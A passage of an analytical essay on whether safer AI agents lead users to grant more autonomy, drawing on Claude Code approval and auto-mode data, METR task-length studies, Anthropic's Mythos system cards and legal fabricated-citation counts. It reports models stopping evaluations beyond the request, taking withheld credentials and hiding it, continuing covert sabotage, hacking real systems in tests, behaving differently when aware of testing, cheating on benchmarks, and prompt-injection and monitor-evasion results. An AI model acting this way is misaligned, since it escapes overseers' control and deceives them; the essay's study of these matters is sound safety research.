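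*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people may keep approving because they are tired or need to finish their work, rather than because they trust the agent more. Such approvals don't count towards the offset share, because a user tired by hundreds of prompts would check badly even if the agent had never improved. The decline during Anthropic's sessions could be due to fatigue or growing trust, since seeing 50 harmless prompts could cause either. Only Dell'Acqua randomly varied the AI's quality, so the evidence that people check badly is much stronger than the evidence that safer AI causes this.

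### Replacing the human check

If people approve almost everything, replacing their approval with something better need not raise u. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automatic checker allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic ran the checker on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that it had shown to the testers. The checker blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

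Replacing the testers with the checker would therefore cut u from 0.86 to 0.11. Exposure would have to grow almost eightfold to cancel the reduction. Anthropic reports that auto-mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes, which is far less than that.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

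This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode. People who approve by hand may be working on more sensitive systems, where mistakes do more damage. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety system flags auto-mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manually approved ones, the two modes would have the same rate of serious harm across all sessions. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, with a model as the judge, in an announcement that promoted it, so an independent replication would be valuable.

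The checker does worse on some other tests. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the checker missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that its agents attempted in real work without the user's authorisation. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested a newer version against simulated attacks, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. A careful reviewer who catches nearly every dangerous action would still be better, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

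The benefit also depends on what happens after the checker spots a problem. In another group in Yan's experiment, a model let eight of the 18 actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, so the model's own uncaught share was zero. Participants then approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time. Some may have legitimately decided that they liked the idea, but only a little over half of the unrequested actions were stopped, even though the model had caught them all.

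## How much autonomy and use AI models are being given

The damage from weak checking depends on how often people skip the check altogether and how much work they hand over. The most detailed public evidence on both comes from Claude Code, because Anthropic can follow its own product's sessions from start to finish. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's public API, which other firms use to build products on its models.

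### Approvals, interruptions and long runs

People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.)

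Anthropic infers that people shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption can come too late to save a deleted file, and many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In 32% of sampled interruptions, the user wanted to correct Claude or supply missing technical context. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

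The rise in automatic approval matters less if manual approval catches few errors. Suppose nothing stops errors in automatically approved sessions. If people who approve by hand miss 86% of errors, as Anthropic's paid testers did, then raising the share of automatically approved sessions from 20% to 40% increases the uncaught share of errors, u, by 3%, from 0.89 to 0.92. If they miss only 40%, roughly the figure in Yan's experiment, u increases by 23%, from 0.52 to 0.64. A 23% increase would more than cancel a 10% fall in the per-use rate, but would offset only a small part of a fivefold fall.

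The median turn stayed near 45 seconds throughout the study, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the three months to early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks. The influx of new users also makes the steady median hard to interpret, since individual users could be handing over longer jobs while newcomers' shorter turns pull the median down.

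Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there were fewer mistakes to correct, so the drop doesn't establish that they checked less carefully. If success had doubled from 30% to 60%, for example, failures would have fallen by 43%, close to the 39% fall in interventions.

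On the public API, 73% of actions appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each action from its context, and Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People appeared to be involved less often in the most complex tasks (67% of actions) than in the simplest (87%). The sample contained almost a million actions, so about 8,000 appeared irreversible, although some of these were probably tests.

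### Standing permissions and new defaults

Users can also grant permission in advance. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets Claude run certain commands without asking. A narrow rule may be harmless, but most of these were broad, with 5% allowing any command and another 43% allowing Claude to run a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send data. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told Claude not to ask again about commands.

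The company then made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same default for most of its apps. In auto mode, an automatic checker replaces most approvals. The change greatly increases autonomy as the February study measured it. But auto mode does not apply the broadest standing permissions, so a user who had let Claude run any Python script now gets more checking than before.

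No other developer seems to have published equally detailed figures on how people supervise its agents. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a similar choice between an automatic reviewer and full access. Trajectory Labs tested the effect of such settings by planting malicious instructions in material that agents read while working. With GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, 5.8% of attacks succeeded under automatic review and 19.0% under full access, so removing the reviewer more than tripled the success rate. Against the latest Claude models of July 2026, only 0.09% succeeded even with permission checks off. In this test, differences between models mattered far more than the permission setting. However, Anthropic paid for the test, which covered only one kind of failure.

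### How longer tasks can hide a gain

When people trust an agent with longer tasks, fewer errors per step may not mean fewer errors per task. Suppose that one mistake at any step ruins the task, and that mistakes are independent and equally likely throughout. The formula from the first section, 1 − (1 − h)^T, then gives the chance of failure:

| Error rate per step | 50-step task | 500-step task |
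|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% |

If the developer cuts the error rate per step tenfold and users respond with tasks ten times as long, tasks fail about as often as before. This is because, when the error rate per step, h, is small, a task's chance of failure depends almost entirely on h × T, where T is the number of steps.

Whether total harm also stays the same depends on how many tasks people run. If one 500-step task replaces ten 50-step tasks, the total number of steps is unchanged, but the expected number of failures falls from about four to 0.4. The user then gets the full benefit of the improved reliability, unless a failure in a long task does more damage. The number of failures stays the same only if people run as many tasks as before, each ten times as long, in which case they get ten times as much work done.

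Survival analysts call the assumption behind this arithmetic a constant hazard. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied it to results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had measured how long skilled people needed for 170 tasks, mostly in software, and then how often AI agents completed them. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Every agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

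chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ half-life)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, meaning that it completed half of the tasks of that length. By this formula, it should complete 80% of 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate of the task length for 80% success was 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error. For 99% success, the tasks would have to take under a minute.

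One reason to expect a constant risk of failure is that a long task has many parts that all have to work, and agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. But Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, in which the accumulated risk of failure grows with task length raised to a power k. If k is 1, the risk stays constant throughout the task, and if k is below 1, it declines. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord changed his mind in response, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 that the risk probably declines as a task proceeds.

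Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves can't support this conclusion. Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and the agents still going after several hours are disproportionately those with easy tasks. The average risk can therefore appear to fall even if it is constant or rising within every task. METR's data contain large differences of this kind. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

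Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to separate the two explanations. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results are evidence against a constant or declining risk within a task, but only under assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

This dispute matters because k determines how much of a safety gain longer tasks offset. In the example above, the 500-step task at a tenth of the old risk fails 39% of the time if k is 1. If k is 0.6, it fails 18% of the time, so more than half of the improvement remains. If k is 1.6, which is roughly what another team's repeated runs imply in Zhao's model, it fails 86% of the time, so the longer task more than cancels the tenfold gain.

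### How long the tasks have become

METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can finish by how long the tasks take a person, and this length has grown very quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on 20 November 2026. By then, the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length was doubling every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year.

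The trend in time horizons is more certain than the time horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cheating by models also affects the estimates. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWeek, 2026) reports that the model's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted its cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success.

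If the failure rate per minute of human work is constant within a task, a tenfold increase in the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate means a tenfold fall in that failure rate. Users who lengthened their tasks at the same pace would therefore see no fall in the share that failed. Actual use seems to have changed much more slowly. At METR's latest rate, the length of task models can complete would nearly quadruple in seven months. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that the estimated market value of the average Claude Code task rose by 27% over the seven months to April 2026. Value is only a rough guide to length, but the typical user probably did not offset a tenfold gain in reliability by handing over tasks ten times as long.

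There are two further reasons not to use METR's task lengths to predict harm. First, a failed task usually means only that the agent did not finish the work. The per-use rate, p, concerns misbehaviour, which is rarer and may not improve at the same speed. Second, agents stop to consult people. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and each pause gives the user a chance to catch a mistake before the agent continues.

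Anthropic sees evidence of a "deployment overhang", in which people grant models less autonomy than the models can handle. Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours, yet even the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic also cites the rise in success among its own staff. If the company is right, users have some of the restraint that Trammell's model requires, and could relax it as models improve. But Anthropic acknowledges that task lengths and turn lengths are not directly comparable. METR measures how long a person would take, and agents usually work several times faster. At seven times human speed, a five-hour task takes 43 minutes, so the longest turns may already be close to the limit of what the model can do.

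### Growth in the volume of use

Exposure, N, depends on how many people use agents and how often, as well as on autonomy, which affects how much an agent does in each task. The number of Claude Code users doubled in about six weeks in early 2026, and Anthropic says they use it for an average of 20 hours a week. Anthropic also says that the share of projects with signs of coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

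The best available industry-wide figure is for supply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated in *Data Insights* in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Computing capacity in general grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Epoch AI's figures for individual companies are similar. It estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year, and its *Our latest work* lists a finding that Anthropic's spending on computing is also growing fourfold a year.

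If use grew as fast as the capacity to run agents, and checking and severity stayed the same, the per-use rate would have to fall by 78% a year to keep total harm constant. Actual use may have grown more slowly or more quickly than capacity, since companies also use chips for training and may leave some idle. Longer tasks also take up more capacity, so the number of tasks could grow more slowly than the number of steps.

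The kind of work has changed as well as the amount. Between October 2025 and April 2026, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of Claude Code sessions, while operating software, which includes deploying it and running live systems, rose from 14% to 21%. This shift may have raised severity, s, because a mistake on a live system can affect customers immediately. Writing and data analysis, where errors may be harder to catch with automated tests, doubled to about 20% of sessions.

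### Why people grant more autonomy

*The AI Safety Paradox*, a post on the programmer's blog Pointers Gone Wild, makes a case for risk compensation. It argues that as agents become more competent, people trust them more and connect them to more tools, so failures become rarer but can do more damage. The argument is plausible, but the post offers no data and does not separate several possible causes. People may relax because they have used an agent for a long time, because it is more capable, or because it misbehaves less. Only the last of these would reduce the benefit of making the model better behaved.

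The February study provides some evidence that better models are not the whole explanation. If autonomy depended only on the model, the longest turns should have jumped whenever Anthropic released a new one. Instead they lengthened smoothly, which Anthropic attributes to growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements, among other possible causes. The same reasoning applies to better behaviour, which also arrives with a new release. But it rules out only an immediate response, because turns would also lengthen smoothly if people needed several weeks to switch models and discover what the new one can do.

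Habit is a strong candidate explanation, since experienced users use automatic approval twice as often as inexperienced ones. But new users have to approve every action by default, so some of the increase comes from people finding a setting they already wanted. Heavy users may also have been unusually willing to skip approvals from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out was averaging about five a day.

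Even if experience does make users trust an agent more, the agent may not have become safer. A new user may overestimate how often it misbehaves, then relax and give the same model more autonomy after learning otherwise. Swedish drivers similarly relaxed after discovering that driving on the right was less dangerous than they had feared.

The number of actions Claude takes per prompt also varies with the user's expertise and what they ask for. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, each prompt from an expert in the subject led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. After controlling for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale added 9%, or about 41% from bottom to top. Much of the raw difference therefore comes from what experts ask for and which models they use. Claude took about 16 actions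 per prompt when it made most of the planning decisions and eight when the user kept control of how to do the work.

Convenience is another cause. Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, told Anthropic that its engineers had been moving towards switching off permission prompts because they were tired of them.

The move to auto mode comes closest to a documented case of a safety gain leading to more autonomy, because Anthropic cited its safety tests as a reason for changing the default. But the gain was in the automatic checker, which lowers the share of misbehavior that goes uncaught. Anthropic also wanted users to have fewer interruptions and get more work done. It would therefore be wrong to count the resulting growth in autonomy as a response to better-behaved models.

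### Isolating a response to better behaviour

The cleanest evidence would come from an experiment in which a developer randomly gave users one of two versions of an agent that were equally capable, fast and expensive but differed in how often they took harmful actions. If people with the better-behaved version switched off more prompts, set longer tasks or granted access to more sensitive systems, its behaviour would be the cause. Dell'Acqua's experiment also used random assignment, but its versions differed in accuracy, and its recruiters couldn't give the machine more access or more to do. Telling only some users about the improvement would show whether they respond to what they notice or to what the company advertises. The experiment would have to last for months, since people may take that long to change their habits.

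It would also have to record errors that nobody caught. Suppose the better version misbehaves half as often, and its users skip approvals in 50% of sessions instead of 40%. If manual approval misses 60% of errors and there is no other check, the share of errors that go uncaught, u, rises from 0.76 to 0.80, and the offset share is only about 0.05. A large change in settings can therefore have a small effect on harm. If the same users also handed over twice as many tasks because they trusted the agent more, the offset share would be about 1.1, and the safer version would increase total harm by about 5%.

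A researcher who couldn't run an experiment could look for an update that fixed one kind of misbehaviour and changed nothing else, then follow the same users before and after it. Comparing them with users who stayed on the old version would indicate how much autonomy was growing regardless of the update. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code usage records with productivity data from GitHub. Similar records from several firms could support this comparison if they also included permissions and errors.

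In August, Claude Code made auto mode the default for individual and team plans first, while large companies and API customers still had to choose it. Comparing the two groups could show how much a new default increases autonomy, but it would be less useful for learning how people respond to better behaviour. That would require a similar staggered release in which the model misbehaved less but the permission settings stayed the same.

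## How one developer's best-behaved model became its riskiest

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In its *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of the model, the company called it the best-aligned model it had released, on essentially every measure it had, but also said that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. A model is well aligned if it behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive security work, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

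Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating covers less than total harm, H, because it includes only actions by the model that could make a later catastrophe more likely, such as corrupting safety research, and excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic separately assessed how likely the model was to attempt such actions and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. These two likelihoods correspond roughly to the per-use rate, p, and the uncaught share, u.

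### The mountaineering guide

Anthropic explains how a better-behaved model could pose more risk by comparing it to a mountaineering guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice. Clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs, and the guide can take them to more remote places, which can add more danger than the guide's extra care removes.

Anthropic gives three reasons why this might apply to AI. A more capable model can do more damage when it pursues the wrong aim or badly misunderstands a request, which raises severity, s. It also tends to complete tasks in ways that ordinary users find harder to follow, which raises u even if people check as carefully as before, so this effect is distinct from automation complacency. Finally, people can get more out of a capable model by giving it more autonomy and access to more important systems, so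 they have an incentive to supervise it less closely, which raises u, and to expand its access, which raises s.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) call the comparison faulty in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They object that the comparison treats software as a person whom clients trust and makes the danger look voluntary, since climbers choose their mountain. They instead compare AI to an airliner's engine, and to some extent to the airliner itself, with the public as passengers.

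This is a good objection to what the comparison implies about consent. People whose data an agent exposes may have had no say in its use, just as pedestrians have no say in how fast a belted driver goes. But the objection doesn't affect the mechanism. For example, an airline could respond to a more reliable engine by flying longer routes over water.

### Fewer unwanted actions, more serious results

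Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6. Attempts to misuse Mythos Preview in adversarial tests succeeded less than half as often, and behaviours related to deception also fell by more than half. But when testers started the model partway through an act of sabotage, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran this test and found that most of the continued sabotage was covert.

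An automated system also reviewed records of how Anthropic's own staff used the model. It reported the following rates per completion, meaning per response from the model:

| Behaviour | Share of monitored completions |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction | Under 0.01% |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% |
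| Putting confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open | Under 0.0002% |

*Behaviour of Mythos Preview and its earlier versions in internal use.*

These rates are low, but a rate of 0.01% would still mean 100 attempts in every million completions. The rates are also upper limits, and there are no matching figures for Opus 4.6, so they can't show how much behaviour improved in real work.

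Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. In one, the model published internal technical material that the user had not wanted to make public. In another, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, but it stopped similar evaluations for every user, despite a warning to be careful. It also obtained login credentials that Anthropic had withheld and, in a few cases, hid what it had done.

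Nearly all the incidents, including all of the most severe ones, involved earlier versions of the model. Anthropic changed the model's training in response and saw no misbehaviour that severe from the final version. Yet even the earlier versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. Anthropic concludes that the final model takes reckless or destructive actions unusually rarely, but that the consequences tend to be more dramatic when it does.

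An example with invented figures shows how much severity can matter. Suppose an older model makes 1,000 uncaught errors a month, of which 999 cost $100 each and one costs $1 million. Total harm is about $1.1 million. A newer model makes half as many errors, but people have given it access to more important systems, and one of its 500 errors still costs $1 million, while the rest cost $100 each. Total harm falls by less than 5%, because average severity has nearly doubled, from about $1,100 to $2,100. If people granted the extra access because the new model made fewer errors, the offset share is about 0.91. If they would have granted it to any equally capable model, the offset share is 0.

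A few dozen incidents are far too few to estimate average severity this way, because a single very severe one could outweigh all the others.

Mythos Preview may also have behaved worse in real work than in tests. Anthropic reviewed it for 24 hours before giving staff wide access, but missed the most worrying behaviour. That behaviour occurred in long working sessions on networked computers, which were difficult to imitate in automated tests. The company admits that it didn't know how risky the early versions were when it first deployed them. In Trammell's model, a developer who overestimates how much safety work has been done takes more risk than it intends, and something similar may have happened here.

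### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's later models did not behave steadily better, and its risk rating rose during the year.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Alignment test results | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Best of any Claude model so far | Very low, but higher than before |
| June | Mythos 5 | Slightly behind Mythos Preview | Very low |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Better than Mythos 5, slightly behind Opus 5 | Low |

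In June Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners and released Fable 5, the same model with additional safeguards, to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two kept the "very low" rating but noted that general release opened new pathways to harm. It added two ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe to its list: undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions within major governments. This is an increase in exposure, N, although Anthropic did not measure it.

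Anthropic's August risk report raised the rating to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The August report added that Anthropic's arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. So the company raised the rating because of this uncertainty, not because it had measured more use or found that people were supervising models less.

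Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during evaluations. An outside partner had built the evaluations and mistakenly connected them to the internet, while telling the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, which the company found in August. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

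Five days after the first disclosure, AISI reported a separate problem from its own tests of Mythos 5, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found rates of under 0.01%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a run contains many completions and these were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards. Still, they show that a rate from everyday work could badly mislead someone who gives a model more dangerous work. The harder climbs in Anthropic's comparison may increase p as well as s.

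Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents on poor operational security and on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, describes an example of motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 correctly recognised that an action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

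The incidents were also evidence of how much misbehaviour goes uncaught. According to the letter, the earliest of the first three went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The fourth, from January, went unnoticed for about seven months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, asks how Anthropic can be sure that its monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour if it missed these cases. That seems a fair question and a good reason to raise the rating, even if the models themselves had not become more dangerous.

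These events are poor evidence that better behaviour led to riskier use. A configuration error, not a decision to trust the models more, caused the first four incidents. The January case involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which predates Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not know about this serious incident when it compared the two models in April.

Anthropic's late-September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 repeats the "low" rating. The scale has so few levels that risk could have fallen or risen a lot without changing the rating.

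The alignment results for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, are harder to interpret because the model seemed to notice more often than its predecessors that it was being tested. In one set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs inside Mythos 5.2 that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction. If the awareness made the model more careful, p is higher in real use than in the tests.

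### How much of the added risk was compensation

Anthropic attributes the higher risk of Mythos Preview to its capabilities and the new uses they allow, not to worse behaviour. The model's greater power to do damage and its less familiar methods would have raised s and u even if it had behaved as Opus 4.6 did. Neither increase is risk compensation, because the safety gain did not cause it.

Anthropic says that the model reached unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment, and that staff "accordingly" began using it quite broadly, often with more powerful access and less frequent human interaction than earlier models had. This wider access is a more direct example of risk compensation than the switch to auto mode in Claude Code, because the model's own behaviour had improved.

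Even so, Anthropic doesn't say how much of the wider access was due to better behaviour and how much to better work. The mountaineering comparison has the same problem, since clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs mainly for their skill rather than their caution.

Researchers outside the company also emphasise capability. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons: more capable AIs may be more likely to become seriously misaligned, people will use them more and give them more access, and the AIs can cause harm more easily. Only the second could be risk compensation, and Redwood Research thinks people don't yet give AIs high-stakes work mainly because the AIs aren't capable enough. If so, people would have given Mythos Preview much of its wider access even if its behaviour hadn't improved.

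The same article estimates how bad the risk would be if a developer made no special effort against subtle misalignment. It equates the risk to a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover for AIs that triple the speed of AI research, and to a 25% chance for AIs just able to automate that research fully. These are very uncertain guesses, but if the risk did grow a hundredfold, halving p would offset little of the increase.

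Yet capability alone might not have been enough for staff to grant wider access. Anthropic's research leaders considered the findings of the 24-hour review before they let staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, and would presumably have refused if the review had found signs of hidden hostile goals. If wider access required both greater capability and better behaviour, staff would not have granted it without the improvement in behaviour. The access would then count towards the offset share, even though capability was what made it useful.

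The June release is a clearer case of safety work leading to more exposure. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public mainly because of its cybersecurity capabilities, and the company credits new safeguards with making Fable 5 safe to release. Anthropic resembles Trammell's developer, who holds back until safety work makes it worthwhile to go further. The safeguards address misuse by blocking dangerous requests in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and testers found the cybersecurity ones extremely difficult to break. But the release also gave many more people a model that could misbehave on its own, which the safeguards were not mainly designed to prevent.

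## Whether total harm from AI misbehaviour is rising

People who track AI errors can count only those that someone notices, and they rarely know how much use produced them. Invented citations in court filings come closest to being properly recorded, because judges often describe them in public decisions. Typically, a lawyer or someone representing themselves asks a language model to draft a legal document. The model cites a case that doesn't exist, or a real case that doesn't support the argument, and the person files the document without checking it.

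### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, started a public database of such cases in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI made up, and a few in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. Many entries record only a warning. The database does not cover the larger, unknown number of fake citations that no court has discussed.

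The number of recorded cases therefore depends on four things:

recorded cases = N × p × u × d

N is the number of documents people draft with AI, p is the chance that a draft contains a bad citation, and u is the share of those errors that the filer misses. The new factor, d, is the share of filed errors that a court notices and writes about and that Charlotin then finds. It is not a factor in total harm. If judges get better at spotting fake citations, Charlotin's count goes up while the damage probably goes down.

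Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives the latest figures, from 23 November 2026. The total was 2,334.

| Period | Recorded cases | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 944 | – |
| January to March 2026 | 462 | 154 |
| April to June 2026 | 435 | 145 |
| July to September 2026 | 376 | 125 |
| 1 October to 23 November 2026 | 117 | about 65 |

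*The figure for the years before 2026 is the total minus the 2026 cases.*

The count seems to be falling after a very steep rise. In November 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden 'AI Tax' May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) described such errors as growing exponentially. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 4 American cases involving a lawyer in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 12 October 2026.

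The latest figures will grow as Charlotin finds more decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at 712 in late December 2025. The database now has about 944 cases from before 2026, so about a quarter of them were missing at the time. A copy from early May 2026 listed 1,398 cases. The November version has nearly 1,600 from the same period, assuming cases in the second quarter were spread evenly.

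The third quarter is only 86 cases short of the first, so delay could explain much of the fall over the summer. It very probably also explains some of the sharper drop since October. The data show, however, that the rapid growth of 2025 did not continue.

### How often successive models invent citations

If newer models invented far fewer citations, that could explain the change. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested eight generations of ChatGPT, each the default for free users in its time. They gave every model the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations against legal databases. The GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o release of 2024 invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%, an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

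Even a low error rate per citation can put errors in a large share of documents. The tests produced 736 documents with an average of about 11 citations each. If errors are independent, a document with 11 citations has a 13% chance of containing at least one invented case at GPT-4o's best rate and a 53% chance at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and GPT-4o cited much less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, which makes its citations harder to check.

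*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found a similar pattern in academic references. It compared older and newer models from the same families, and every newer model invented more references per response, even where the share of references that were invented did not rise. One possible explanation, which the paper did not test, is that developers train newer models to look up sources with a search tool, and the models keep citing sources when they don't have one. In the harm formula, p per document can therefore rise while p per citation stays level or falls.

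Other comparisons are more encouraging. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that GPT-4o-mini invented 45.3% of its academic references, while GPT-5-mini invented only 11.4%. But Anthropic's haiku-4.5 had the highest rate in the study, so newer models are not reliably better.

Charlotin told Robert that the decline in cases was largely due to better models and tools. The tests by Liu and colleagues don't contradict this, because they stop at GPT-5.1 and most of the decline came later. But they make it hard to attribute the earlier rise to people using outdated models, since free users of ChatGPT received each new default as it came out. The database can't settle the matter either, because Vaquill found that the entries for about four in five American cases involving a lawyer did not name the AI tool.

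### How much legal work uses AI

Lawyers' use of AI has grown quickly. In a survey reported by the legal software company 8am (2026), 69% of legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that the survey covered more than 1,300 people in September and October 2025. Another survey, described in Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), found that the share of law-firm attorneys using AI at least three times a week rose from 27% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. Both surveys count people, so they would not show any growth in the number of documents each person drafts.

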